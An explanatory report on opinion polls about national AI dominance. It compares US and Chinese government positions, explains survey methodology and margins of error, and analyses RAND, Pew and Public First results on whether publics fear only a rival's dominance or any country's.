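# Whose AI dominance publics fear: opinion data from the United States, China, Europe and elsewhere

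## AI dominance, the governments' positions and how opinion on it is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work which otherwise takes human thought, such as writing, programming, translating or recognising a face. Companies in the United States and China build most of the strongest systems, and each government treats AI as a source of national power and objects to the other dominating it. Pollsters have asked people in many countries how they feel about AI, whom they trust to regulate it and how much it matters which country comes out ahead. The results bear on whether ordinary people fear only a foreign power's dominance of AI or would fear anyone's, including their own country's, which officials rarely ask. They are easy to misread because politicians and pollsters use "leadership", "dominance" and "winning" almost interchangeably.

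### A lead and dominance

A country or company has an AI lead when it is ahead of others in developing or using AI. It has AI dominance when its lead is large enough for it to impose terms on everyone else.

The trade in advanced chips used to train and run AI gives an example of each. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the best AI chip China could buy under licence was still the H200, a second-tier product from the American company Nvidia. He added that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If he is right, the United States has a lead in chips, but that lead alone does not determine what other countries must do.

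In the same week, the US Commerce Department began to require licences for shipments of advanced American AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, exempting companies headquartered in the United States. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* describes the purpose as stopping Chinese firms from using such chips through data centres in third countries. Washington now sets the conditions on which five countries outside the rivalry can get a key input, which is a form of dominance, though partial and limited to that input. Bessent noted that China was ordering few H200s while it built its own supply, and Beijing threatened countermeasures.

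Strategists usually mean something much larger by AI dominance. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" became popular in US policy circles under President Biden. The phrase stood for the idea that whoever first built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system able to match people at most intellectual work, would gain lasting supremacy. No country has such an advantage, and whether AGI would provide one can only be forecast. A person can want their country to lead in chips or chatbots and still dread one country gaining that kind of supremacy.

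### The American position

In July 2025 the White House published its national AI strategy, *America's AI Action Plan*, under the heading "Winning the Race". On the opening page, President Trump calls it a national security imperative to achieve and maintain "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". According to the government's web page for the plan, *AI Action Plan*, whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set the global standards" and gain the economic and security benefits.

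The dominance the Trump administration seeks is therefore largely commercial. David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, described winning as a world that runs on American technology rather than China's, and Transformer reports that several of Trump's advisers reject the premise that AGI is close. The Biden administration, by contrast, restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022 partly because it believed the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. The two administrations disagreed about what winning means and how to do it, but both wanted the United States to win. Bessent stated this preference most bluntly in a post on X, where he said the real threat to AI safety is any country other than the United States setting the global standard.

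Trump's statements in the autumn of 2026 focus more on leadership and avoiding regulation. Before his talks with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Washington in September, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China wanted the same, according to The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called the United States the "world leader" in superintelligence, his administration's preferred name for all AI, and rejected any "globalist regulation" of it, according to News' *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026).

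### The Chinese position

Chinese officials have long used "hegemony" to mean one country's domination of others. In September 2026, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that neither China nor the United States should engage in "hegemonic or bullying behavior" or seek a one-sided absolute advantage. He was speaking about the whole relationship, not AI in particular. His remarks appeared in *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, an article in a Los Angeles Times supplement paid for by the state newspaper China Daily.

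*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (Xi, 2026), delivered in Shanghai on 17 July, is China's fullest statement on AI. Xi said AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He called for a global framework based on consensus, with an important role for the United Nations, and for help for poorer countries in building their own capacity. He also opposed "overstretching the national security concept", Beijing's standing complaint about American export controls. He welcomed the founding in Shanghai of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China had promoted, and promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes over five years.

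Fortune (2026) reported Xi as saying that no single nation should dominate AI, but the official English text contains neither "dominate" nor "hegemony". The difference in meaning is small, but it matters when comparing the speech with polls, because the speech's phrase "solo performance" could as easily describe a country that develops AI alone as one that dictates terms.

Taken literally, Xi's formula rules out Chinese dominance too, but it is unclear how far it reflects Beijing's aims. In 2017 China's State Council set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, so Beijing opposes AI dominance while seeking a lead of its own, and a government that is behind in chips has obvious reasons to recommend sharing. In Tsinghua CISS's *Beyond the AI race* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University presents leading in AI and sharing it as compatible aims, describing China as both one of the world's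 leading AI powers and the champion of AI as a global public good. Outside observers differ on how hard China is racing. Transformer, which argues against the American picture of a race, notes that China's main blueprint for spreading AI through its economy does not mention AGI, and that the 2026 five-year plan refers only to exploring paths towards it. Neither document shows what Beijing would do with a commanding lead.

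### The talks of autumn 2026

Beijing confirmed in May 2026 that China and the United States would hold a formal dialogue on AI, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). Trump and Xi announced one during Xi's visit in September, along with a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reprints both governments' statements, in which the White House calls it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and the Chinese State Council calls it an "AI Dialogue". Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reports in *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026) that Xi urged the two countries in his talks with Trump to use their respective strengths "rather than guard against each other".

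Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. After the leaders met again in Shenzhen, he announced a further agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In the same interview, AsiaOne reports, he said that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Chinese coverage also combines cooperation with rivalry. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports both Xi's call for coordination against AI's safety risks and his ministries' opposition to the new chip rule. The agreements so far cover accidents and military command but not which country is ahead, and neither government described its own country's lead as a danger in these statements.

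### What pollsters ask

Pollsters studying AI and international rivalry usually ask which country is ahead, how important or worrying it would be for a named country to lead, or how far respondents trust a government or bloc to regulate AI effectively ("trust to regulate"). Few ask about dominance in the strict sense, where one actor can dictate to the rest.

A survey by RAND, an American research organisation, shows how leadership can be confused with dominance. In the spring of 2025 it asked 2,000 Americans to rate from 0 to 10 how important it was for the United States to be "the world leader" in AI, and how concerned they would be if China became the world leader. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) refers to the importance that men and women attach to "U.S. dominance" and concludes that the public broadly shares the White House's view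 of a race for dominance, although the survey did not ask about dominance. The questions also could not identify people who feared both countries' leadership, because respondents could express concern about a Chinese lead but could rate an American lead no lower than "unimportant".

### Samples and margins of error

How well a poll represents a population depends first on how the pollster found the respondents. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection, for instance because the pollster draws addresses or telephone numbers at random. An opt-in panel is a pool of volunteers, usually online, from which the pollster draws respondents. Pollsters weight both kinds of sample, counting some answers more than others so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age, sex and education. Weighting can correct only for the traits it includes.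 People who volunteer for online surveys may be more comfortable with technology than others of the same age and education, which could bias a poll about AI. In countries where many people are offline, an online panel may miss much of the population.

Opt-in panels are nevertheless cheap and quick, and they work well for experiments in which the pollster gives different wordings to randomly chosen halves of the sample. Comparing the halves gives valid results for the people on the panel, even where the overall percentages are doubtful.

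The margin of error expresses how far a poll result may differ from the true figure because of chance in sampling. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* gives some answer, the usual 95 per cent margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With a share near one half, that is about 2.2 percentage points for 2,000 respondents, 3.1 for 1,000 and 6.9 for a subgroup of 200. Weighting generally widens it. A change between two separate polls of 1,000 people has to exceed roughly 4.4 points to be unlikely to result from chance alone. The formula assumes random selection, so a margin reported for an opt-in panel depends on a model of how the volunteers resemble everyone else. The margin also doesn't account for the effect of leading questions.

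### Answer options

A labelled scale offers answers in words, such as "very concerned", "somewhat concerned", "not too concerned" and "not at all concerned". Pollsters often combine the top two into a single share who are concerned, a figure that doesn't distinguish mild concern from strong concern. On a 0–10 scale, usually only the two ends are labelled, and the analyst decides afterwards which scores count as concern.

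The choice of cut-off can change the headline figure. RAND's question about American leadership used a scale from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). About 37 per cent chose 10, about 57 per cent chose 8 or above, and 72 per cent, the figure the analysts report, chose 6 or above. A further 13 per cent chose 5, which may mean a moderate opinion or none. All of these summaries are valid, but a reader who compares the 72 per cent with the share who are "very concerned" in another pollster's survey is comparing two different thresholds.

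In a forced choice, respondents must pick between two stated options, such as developing AI quickly to stay ahead of a rival or developing it more slowly with stronger safeguards. This shows which way people lean when they cannot have both, but people who have never considered the matter also have to pick a side unless the poll offers "not sure". Suppose that 40 per cent of a population favour speed, 26 per cent favour safeguards and 34 per cent have no view. A poll that offers "not sure" would report those figures, with no majority for either option. Without it, speed would lead by 57 to 43 if the undecided split evenly, and the result would be a tie if 24 of the 34 points went to safeguards as the more cautious-sounding option. The same public can therefore produce a large "not sure" share in one poll and a clear majority in another.

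### Comparing countries

Pollsters who survey many countries often report the median, which is the middle country's figure when countries are ranked by the share of people giving a particular answer. If the shares in five countries are 10, 20, 30, 60 and 70 per cent, the median is 30, although large majorities hold the view in two of the five. Each country counts once whatever its population, so the median doesn't estimate the share of the world's people who hold a view. Medians for different questions may also come from different countries. If a median of 50 per cent trust one government and a median of 35 per cent trust another, the 15-point gap need not exist in any single country. Comparing countries also assumes that people everywhere can answer with similar freedom. Polls in China need particular caution because respondents living under censorship may give the answer that seems safe,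 and the authorities restrict what researchers can ask.

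## What it would mean for publics to fear the same outcome

Suppose pollsters in two rival countries each drew a flawless sample and found that 72 per cent of people feared the other country's dominance in AI. These results would not show whether the two publics feared the same outcome, because that depends on how people in each country regard their own side's dominance, which the pollsters did not ask.

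### Four possible positions

A person can hold one of four positions, depending on whether they see the rival's AI dominance as a grave harm and whether they see their own country's dominance as one.

| | Own country's dominance is a grave harm | Own country's dominance is acceptable or good |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival's dominance is a grave harm** | Two-sided fear | One-sided fear |
| **Rival's dominance is acceptable or good** | Fear of one's own country only | No fear of dominance |

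People with a two-sided fear object to anyone holding that much power. People with a one-sided fear object to the rival holding it, and American officials' statements imply this position. Fear of only one's own country may be rare, but a dissident or a member of a persecuted minority could have it, expecting their own government to use AI against them long before a foreign one could. A poll that asks only about the rival would group that person with someone who doesn't worry about dominance. For people in a third country, such as Germany or Brazil, the same table works if American and Chinese dominance replace the rival's and one's own.

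The position people hold determines their catastrophe category, the set of outcomes they count as catastrophic. Suppose that in each of two rival countries, A and B, the fearful 72 per cent have a one-sided fear strong enough to count as fear of a catastrophe. For the fearful group in Country A, the category contains only dominance by B, and for the group in Country B, it contains only dominance by A. The two polls produce the same headline, but the categories have no outcome in common. If the fears were two-sided, the headline would be the same, but both categories would contain dominance by A and dominance by B.

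The difference affects what people might accept from their governments. People with mirror-image fears could accept a world in which neither country dominates, but they could also accept their own country winning, so a bid for dominance may look to them like a reasonable way to avoid the outcome they dread. People with two-sided fears see even a win by their own country as a harm, so an agreement that stopped anyone from dominating would protect them from every kind of dominance they fear. Their governments might still race, but could not claim that racing spares citizens the outcome they fear.

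### What two percentages leave open

A poll that asks about both fears but publishes only the two totals does not show exactly how many people hold both. Let *a* be the share of people who fear the rival's dominance and *b* the share who fear their own country's. The share who fear both must lie between max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) and min(*a*, *b*). The upper limit holds because everyone with both fears belongs to the smaller group. The lower limit holds because, if the two groups add up to more than the whole population, at least as many people as the excess must belong to both.

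In RAND's 2025 survey, 72 per cent of respondents rated their concern about a Chinese lead at 6 or more out of 10. As an example, we can treat this figure as *a*, the share who fear Chinese dominance. RAND did not ask about fear of American dominance, so we assume that *b* is 50 per cent. The two shares add up to 122 per cent, so at least 22 per cent of people have both fears, and at most 50 per cent do.

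| Share of the public | Least possible overlap | Greatest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sided fear | 22% | 50% |
| One-sided fear (rival only) | 50% | 22% |
| Fear of own country only | 28% | 0% |
| No fear of dominance | 0% | 28% |

Both columns fit the same two published totals, but one-sided fear is more than twice as common as two-sided fear in the middle column, and the proportions are reversed in the right-hand column. If the two fears were statistically unrelated, the overlap would be 0.72 × 0.50, or 36 per cent, but there is no reason to assume this. Someone who distrusts powerful states in general would tend to have both fears, while a strong patriot would tend to have only one.

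The formula also shows how high the totals must be to establish a two-sided majority. If *a* is 72 per cent, such a majority is impossible unless *b* exceeds 50 per cent, and certain only if *b* exceeds 78 per cent. Between those values, only a count of the people who gave both answers can show whether a majority did.

In RAND's survey, 72 per cent of respondents were concerned about a Chinese lead and 72 per cent considered an American one important. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reported a correlation of 0.56 between the two sets of scores, where 0 would mean no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, so the two groups overlap but are not identical. For yes-or-no answers with correlation *r*, the overlap equals *ab* + *r*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)), where *a* and *b* are the shares holding each view. With *r* at 0.56, about 63 per cent hold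 both views, 9 per cent hold only the first, 9 per cent hold only the second, and 19 per cent hold neither. The true overlap is probably somewhat smaller, because a correlation between full 0–10 scores usually weakens when analysts reduce the scores to above or below a cut-off.

That 63 per cent want the United States ahead and worry about China being ahead, but this doesn't show that they fear only Chinese dominance. The questions were about leads, and someone who wants an American lead may still fear American dominance.

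### Four attitudes that reports merge

Reports on polls about AI rivalry often lump together beliefs about who is ahead, preferences about who should be ahead, trust in who regulates AI, and support for racing. People can hold almost any combination of these attitudes.

Which country is ahead in AI is a question of fact, and many people are unsure of the answer. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a June survey of 3,488 adults, 36 per cent said China was more advanced in developing AI, 12 per cent said the United States was, 18 per cent said they were about equal and 33 per cent were not sure. Asked how important it was for their own country to be the world's leader, 43 per cent said extremely or very important, 34 per cent somewhat important and 22 per cent not too or not at all important.

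Democrats and people who lean Democratic were more likely than their Republican counterparts to think China was ahead (43 to 30 per cent), but much less likely to call American leadership extremely or very important (34 to 54 per cent). Treating the belief that China is ahead as a sign of alarm would therefore wrongly suggest that Democrats were more alarmed than Republicans.

Trust in institutions to regulate AI can shift without any change in the rivalry with China. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that by February 2026 Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans that the US government could regulate AI effectively. The reversal suggests that people partly answer with the current administration in mind. Wanting one's country to lead also doesn't imply wanting its government in charge. Among the respondents to RAND's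 survey who chose an institution to manage advanced AI, more than half picked a multinational or a public-private partnership.

Support for racing depends on what people would give up to stay ahead. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), by the polling firm Change Research, reports that American registered voters consistently chose rules for AI even at the risk of losing the country's lead. Yet people who reject a race do not necessarily want to share control. *AI Governance*, by Fathom, an American non-profit that works on AI policy, reports that 83 per cent supported slowing the development of AGI until people understand the risks better. But respondents preferred international coordination to the United States keeping full control of its AI path by only 49 to 41 per cent.

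The four attitudes may diverge even within one person. An imaginary nurse in Ohio believes that China is ahead in AI but thinks the United States should be. She trusts the European Union more than Washington or the technology companies to regulate AI, and she would accept slower development with stronger safeguards even if China then stayed ahead. Different pollsters could use her answers as evidence that Americans think they are losing, that they want to win, that they look to Europe, and that they reject the race. These views are consistent, because she wants her country to lead but cares more about safeguards. Her four answers would not show whether she fears American dominance.

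### Concern and catastrophe

When people say how concerned they are about an outcome, they combine at least three judgements: how bad it would be, how likely it is, and how much it matters compared with their other concerns. Whether they consider it a catastrophe depends only on how bad it would be. Someone who would regard a rival's AI dominance as catastrophic may therefore feel little concern because they think it will never happen. Another person may be very concerned about a Chinese lead because they expect it to cause job losses, even though they don't consider it a catastrophe.

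Researchers can ask separately how likely an outcome is and how bad it would be. An earlier American survey did this for 15 global risks, and *Appendix C* by GovAI, a research organisation that studies the governance of AI, reports the average answers. Respondents gave weapons of mass destruction the highest impact score, 3.04, although they thought only two of the other risks less likely. Conflict between major countries scored 60 per cent for likelihood and 2.68 for impact. Harmful consequences of AI scored 45 per cent and 2.29, and only the failure to address climate change had a lower impact score. A single question about concern would have hidden the difference between what people expected and what they thought would be worst.

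Definitions of catastrophe differ too. According to GovAI's *Appendix B*, respondents read before answering that a global risk could have a "significant negative impact" on at least 10 per cent of the world's population. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. A worldwide recession could meet GovAI's threshold without approaching the institute's.

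Pollsters who define catastrophe by the number of deaths exclude some fears of AI dominance. A country could use AI to impose terms on the rest of the world without killing anyone, and people living under those terms might still consider their loss of self-government catastrophic.

People may also give little priority to an outcome they think is both catastrophic and likely. The Argument (2026), an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June. Some 27 per cent thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, and 6 per cent listed AI among their top two issues. By the overlap formula, anywhere from none to 6 per cent could have given both answers. The magazine also counted the combination, and found that a quarter of all voters expected extinction without ranking AI as a top issue, which leaves about 2 per cent who did both. If the two answers were unrelated,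 we would expect 1.6 per cent. Allowing for rounding, voters who expected extinction were hardly more likely than others to treat AI as a priority. Some may not have meant the answer seriously, and others may think a government could do nothing about it.

### The 2024 survey of societal-scale risks

A 2024 survey measured severity more directly. American voters and AI experts rated 18 risks from AI large enough to affect whole societies, judging how likely each was and how great its impact would be, on a scale that ended in "Catastrophic". Voters rated the risks as both more likely and more severe than experts did, and they also wanted slower AI development. Both groups preferred international oversight to oversight by national governments or companies.

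Two of the 18 items came close to the subject of dominance. One was an "AI arms race". Respondents could give it the same catastrophic rating because they feared losing, what their own country would do if it won, or accidents along the way. The item is neutral between countries, but it describes a process among rivals and doesn't specify who ends up with the power.

The other item was a "global power shift", which the researchers described as one that "favors authoritarianism". Most American readers would associate that phrase with China. American respondents could use this item to express fear of their own country only if they expected it to become authoritarian. They had no way to record a fear that the United States would gain overwhelming power over other countries while remaining a democracy. We would therefore expect high ratings both from people who feared dominance by only one country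 and from people who feared dominance by either country but were asked about only one. The wording also combines objections to authoritarian government and to concentrated power, so even a rating of "Catastrophic" would not show which of them mattered to the respondent.

The preference for international oversight could reflect a fear of dominance by either side, because people who distrust any single holder of power have a reason to want it shared. It could equally reflect other views, such as a belief that national regulators are incompetent or that one country's rules cannot stop AI companies elsewhere.

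Researchers have since measured several of these things separately. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, practised forecasters with strong records ("superforecasters") and members of the public for the probability that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The public's figure was 35 per cent, against 62 per cent for the median expert and 70 per cent for the median superforecaster. In 2024 voters had been the more pessimistic group. The two results do not show that the public has become less worried, because the earlier researchers asked for ratings of broad risks and the institute asked for the probability of a precisely defined event.

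The institute also asked about authoritarianism without singling out a country. It asked how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian by 2040. Two of them, China and Russia, are authoritarian now, and the eight democracies include the United States. The median expert gave a roughly 25 per cent chance that two of the eight would become authoritarian if AI progresses rapidly. Respondents could therefore include a danger from their own government in their answers, although the question was about how countries govern themselves, not which of them dominates the others.

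The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports a survey of American national security professionals, including former senior officials and retired officers. A majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate to pursue global AI leadership. This majority saw grave danger in their own country's effort to lead, but the respondents are a small elite, and the danger they weighed was a disaster during the pursuit of leadership. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, supported the survey.

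*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed the public in nine countries, asking each person how much they trusted major powers, including China, and whether unchecked AI development could pose existential threats to humanity. American respondents' trust in China averaged 2.90 on a scale from 1 ("Not at all") to 7 ("Completely"). Because the same people answered both questions, analysts can count how many distrust a particular power and also see AI as a threat to humanity. But distrusting a country is a weaker view than believing its dominance would be a catastrophe.

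### A pair of questions that would test two-sided fear

A proper test needs two questions that differ only in the name of the country, put to the same people:

- Suppose the United States gained such a large lead in AI that it could impose its terms on every other country. How good or bad would that be?
- Suppose China gained such a large lead in AI that it could impose its terms on every other country. How good or bad would that be?

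The answers would run from "very good" through "neither good nor bad" to "very bad", with "not sure" as a separate option. The scale has to include good outcomes because people with a one-sided fear may welcome their own country's dominance, which they couldn't express on a scale that starts at "not concerned". Anyone who chose "very bad" would then say whether the outcome would be as bad as a major war. That follow-up distinguishes a grave harm from a catastrophe and gives people in different countries a common point of comparison.

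The order of the questions also matters. Someone who has just called Chinese dominance very bad may say the same of American dominance to be consistent, or may soften the second answer out of loyalty. Pollsters can measure the effect by asking about China first in a randomly chosen half of the interviews. Pew Research Center (2026) took a similar precaution in its June questionnaire by rotating the answers "The U.S. is more advanced than China" and "China is more advanced than the U.S."

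Finally, the pollster would have to publish the share of people in each of the four positions alongside the two totals. A sample of the usual size would be enough. If 36 per cent of 2,000 randomly selected respondents had a two-sided fear, the margin of error would be about 2 points, whereas the totals in the example above left a 28-point range for that share. The pair of questions would be hardest to use in China, where a low count of two-sided fear could reflect either loyalty or caution about answering openly.

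## American fear of a Chinese lead

RAND's 2025 survey measured fear of a rival fairly directly, with questions about how important an American lead in AI was and how concerned people would be about a Chinese lead.

### RAND's two questions

Sargent and colleagues explain that RAND conducted the interviews in March and April 2025 through its American Life Panel, a standing group of survey-takers, most of whom answered on mobile devices. It weighted the answers to match census figures for age, race and education within each sex, and for income by household size. On both questions, 72 per cent gave a score of 6 or more, and about half of those chose 10, the highest score. That was 37 per cent of all respondents for the importance of an American lead and 38 per cent for concern about a Chinese one. Only 15 per cent rated the importance of an American lead below the midpoint.

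The two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.56, so differences in how people rated one lead account for about 31 per cent (0.56 squared) of the differences in how they rated the other. The underlying opinions may be more closely linked, because answers to single questions contain noise. If 30 per cent of the variation in each set of scores came from hasty answers or passing moods, a true correlation of 0.8 would show up as 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. The opinions could also be less closely linked, because people who pick high numbers whatever the question make unrelated attitudes look linked.

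### Whether the fear concerns China or AI

RAND also asked people how familiar they were with AI applications such as ChatGPT, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek and self-driving cars. Among people of the same sex, education and age, those who felt more familiar with AI rated American leadership as more important but were no more or less worried about a Chinese lead. RAND inferred that many Americans want their country to lead because they see opportunity in the technology, whereas fear of a Chinese lead comes from a wider sense of competition with China and has little to do with AI.

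If that is right, the fear is probably one-sided. People who worry about a Chinese lead because it is Chinese have no reason to worry about an American one, while people who think AI gives its leader too much power could fear either.

The evidence for the inference is weaker than it looks. In RAND's chart, concern about China rises slightly with familiarity. That link was too weak to distinguish from chance, but this does not show that there was no link. The inference also requires familiarity to be more strongly linked to one attitude than to the other, and RAND reports no such comparison. Suppose each extra point of familiarity went with 0.12 more points of importance and 0.06 more points of concern, each with a margin of error of 0.08. Only the first figure would be distinguishable from zero. But the difference between them, 0.06, would have a margin of error of about 0.075 even after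 allowing for the correlation between the two answers, so the data would not show that familiarity was linked more strongly to one attitude than to the other.

Familiarity with AI is also an odd measure of whether someone's fear is about AI. Someone who has never used a chatbot may fear AI because of films or the news. Knowing more about AI could also make a Chinese lead seem more consequential and Chinese products seem more ordinary, and these effects could cancel out. RAND notes that DeepSeek became the most downloaded app in both main American app stores after its release in January 2025, two months before the survey.

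*What Americans Think About American Power Today* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2026) reports that Americans would view it negatively if China overtook the United States in power and influence. The question did not mention AI, but a general dislike of being overtaken could carry over to it. In RAND's survey, respondents who were more concerned about a Chinese lead were also more likely to want the US government or private firms to manage advanced AI, which fits a fear rooted in national rivalry.

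The Carnegie poll also suggests that this dislike is often mild. Some 62 per cent did not expect to be worse off themselves if China became the stronger of the two countries. Most Republicans expected their lives to get worse, while most Democrats did not. Newsmax's *Carnegie* (2026) reports that most people aged 65 and over also expected to be worse off, and that YouGov interviewed the 1,500 respondents online in late 2025. If concern about a Chinese AI lead comes from the same general rivalry, much of it may be discomfort at losing first place rather than fear of a catastrophe. However, Carnegie did not describe a China able to dictate terms to Americans, which might have drawn more pessimistic answers.

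If, as RAND infers, feelings about China drive the fear, it should have eased as those feelings warmed. In a July 2026 survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a think tank, Americans gave China an average of 39 on a scale from 0 (very negative) to 100 (very positive), up from 26 in August 2024. Kafura (2026), in *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing*, adds that 57 per cent favoured friendly cooperation with China and 40 per cent favoured limiting the growth of its power. If a new survey repeated RAND's question and still found 72 per cent concerned, that would be good evidence that something specific to AI sustains the fear.

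An experiment would test RAND's reading better. A pollster could randomly assign each respondent one of four questions: how concerned they would be if China led the world in AI, if China led in shipbuilding, if Japan led in AI, or if Japan led in shipbuilding. If people were similarly concerned about both Chinese leads and little concerned about either Japanese lead, that would support RAND's reading. High concern about a Japanese lead in AI would suggest that Americans fear any foreign country leading in AI. RAND's reading is plausible, but the survey does not establish it.

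### Pew's survey of June 2026

In Pew Research Center's June 2026 survey, 43 per cent called an American lead extremely or very important, so the wish for one looks much weaker there than in RAND's survey. Answers differed sharply by age and party.

| Group | Extremely or very important | Not too or not at all important |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 26% | 36% |
| Ages 30–49 | 37% | 25% |
| Ages 50–64 | 51% | 16% |
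| Ages 65 and over | 56% | 11% |
| Republicans and leaners | 54% | 14% |
| Democrats and leaners | 34% | 29% |

Men were more likely than women to consider American leadership extremely or very important (50 to 36 per cent), and graduates were more likely than non-graduates (50 to 39 per cent). More adults under 30 considered it unimportant than considered it extremely or very important.

The age pattern complicates RAND's account of why people want an American lead. Young adults use chatbots the most but are the least keen on an American lead, the opposite of what we would expect if the technology's appeal were the main reason. Carnegie found that younger generations were also more ambivalent about American power in general, so the wish for an AI lead probably reflects attitudes to American power as well as to AI. RAND's ratings also rose with age, but its finding about familiarity compares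 people of similar ages, so familiarity and age can both have an effect.

Most of the gap between Pew's 43 per cent and RAND's 72 per cent comes from which answers each organisation included in its total. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) lists the shares as 22 per cent extremely important, 21 very, 34 somewhat, 13 not too and 9 not at all. Pew's 43 per cent combines the top two answers, and adding "somewhat" raises it to 77 per cent, above RAND's 72. On RAND's scale, just under 45 per cent chose 9 or 10, close to Pew's 43.

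The cut-off probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the RAND and Pew results. It would only if everyone who chose 8 on RAND's scale would have told Pew that American leadership was "somewhat" important, and some would surely have said "very". The wording may explain part of the rest. RAND labelled the top of its scale "critical to U.S. national interest", which encourages patriotic answers, while Pew asked how important leadership was "if at all", which makes it easier to say that it isn't.

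Opinion may also have shifted in the 15 months between the surveys, as Americans grew more pessimistic about AI. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) reports that optimism about AI's effects on the economy and jobs fell between 2025 and 2026, while the share of adults who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI rose from 60 to 68 per cent. If familiarity with AI made people want an American lead, support for one should have grown, but Pew's result shows no sign of that. Because Pew and RAND did not ask the same question, it is unclear how much of the gap reflects a change in opinion.

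Differences in the samples matter less. RAND did not weight its sample by party, and the two parties are 20 points apart in Pew's results. But 5 percentage points too many Republicans in RAND's sample would have raised its overall figure by only about 1 point.

### Which country Americans think is ahead

Two polls published within six weeks of each other in mid-2026 had opposite results on what seems to be the same question. Pew found that three times as many Americans thought China was more advanced in developing AI as thought the United States was. Public First, a British research firm that polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, reportedly found that twice as many Americans put their own country ahead as put China ahead.

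| | Pew Research Center | Public First, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| United States ahead | 12% | 51% |
| China ahead | 36% | 24% |
| About equal | 18% | 25% for all other answers |
| Not sure | 33% | (included above) |
| Timing | 22–28 June | Published by 15 June |

The Public First percentages come from the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China's AI models lead the global race but lack in trust*, and other reports describe the question differently. Dahlkamp (2026), in *People around the world see a winner on AI*, writes that just over half of Americans saw their country as "the dominant AI superpower". The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* refers to which country was ahead on "AI capability and innovation". These are different questions, since someone could think that American companies dominate the world market while Chinese engineers have the more advanced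 technology. None of the three reports reproduces Public First's own tables, which would show which version people answered.

Different answer options could explain only part of the gap between the Pew and Public First results. Pew offered both "about equally advanced" and "not sure", and half of its respondents chose one of them. According to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), people who skip a question are counted separately when "not sure" is offered, so the 33 per cent who answered "not sure" actively chose it. Public First may have offered fewer such options. Removing them could raise the share choosing the United States from Pew's 12 per cent to Public First's 51 per cent, but it could not lower the share choosing China from 36 to 24 per cent, because it can only push people towards one country or the other.

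Chance doesn't explain the lower Chinese share either. The two Chinese shares differ by 12 points, and the margin of error on that difference would be about 3 points if Public First interviewed about 1,200 people in each country.

The remaining possible explanations for the gap between the two polls are their samples and the questions they asked. Pew recruits its panel by random selection of addresses and also interviews some members by telephone. Public First usually runs anonymous online surveys, as it did for the British poll described in *New Polling for Google UK* (Walkden, 2026). An online sample may contain too many people who use AI, but Pew's results show that this would not be enough to explain the gap. Among Americans who use chatbots, 16 per cent said the United States was ahead and 36 per cent said China was. Among Republicans the figures were 17 and 30 per cent, even though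 President Trump had said in June that the country was leading China "by a lot". In none of the groups Pew reports does the share who said the United States was ahead come near 51 per cent.

The Carnegie poll was also conducted online, and 63 per cent of its respondents, including 52 per cent of Republicans, said China had the edge in technology. Online interviewing alone therefore does not lead Americans to put their own country first. The likeliest explanation for the conflict between Public First and Pew is that Public First asked about something closer to dominance or overall standing, while Pew asked about technical progress. If so, both results could be right, with many Americans seeing their country as the leading AI power while believing that China has better technology or is developing it faster. This explanation relies on a guess about Public First's wording, and Pew's figures are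 the safer guide because its exact question and answers are public.

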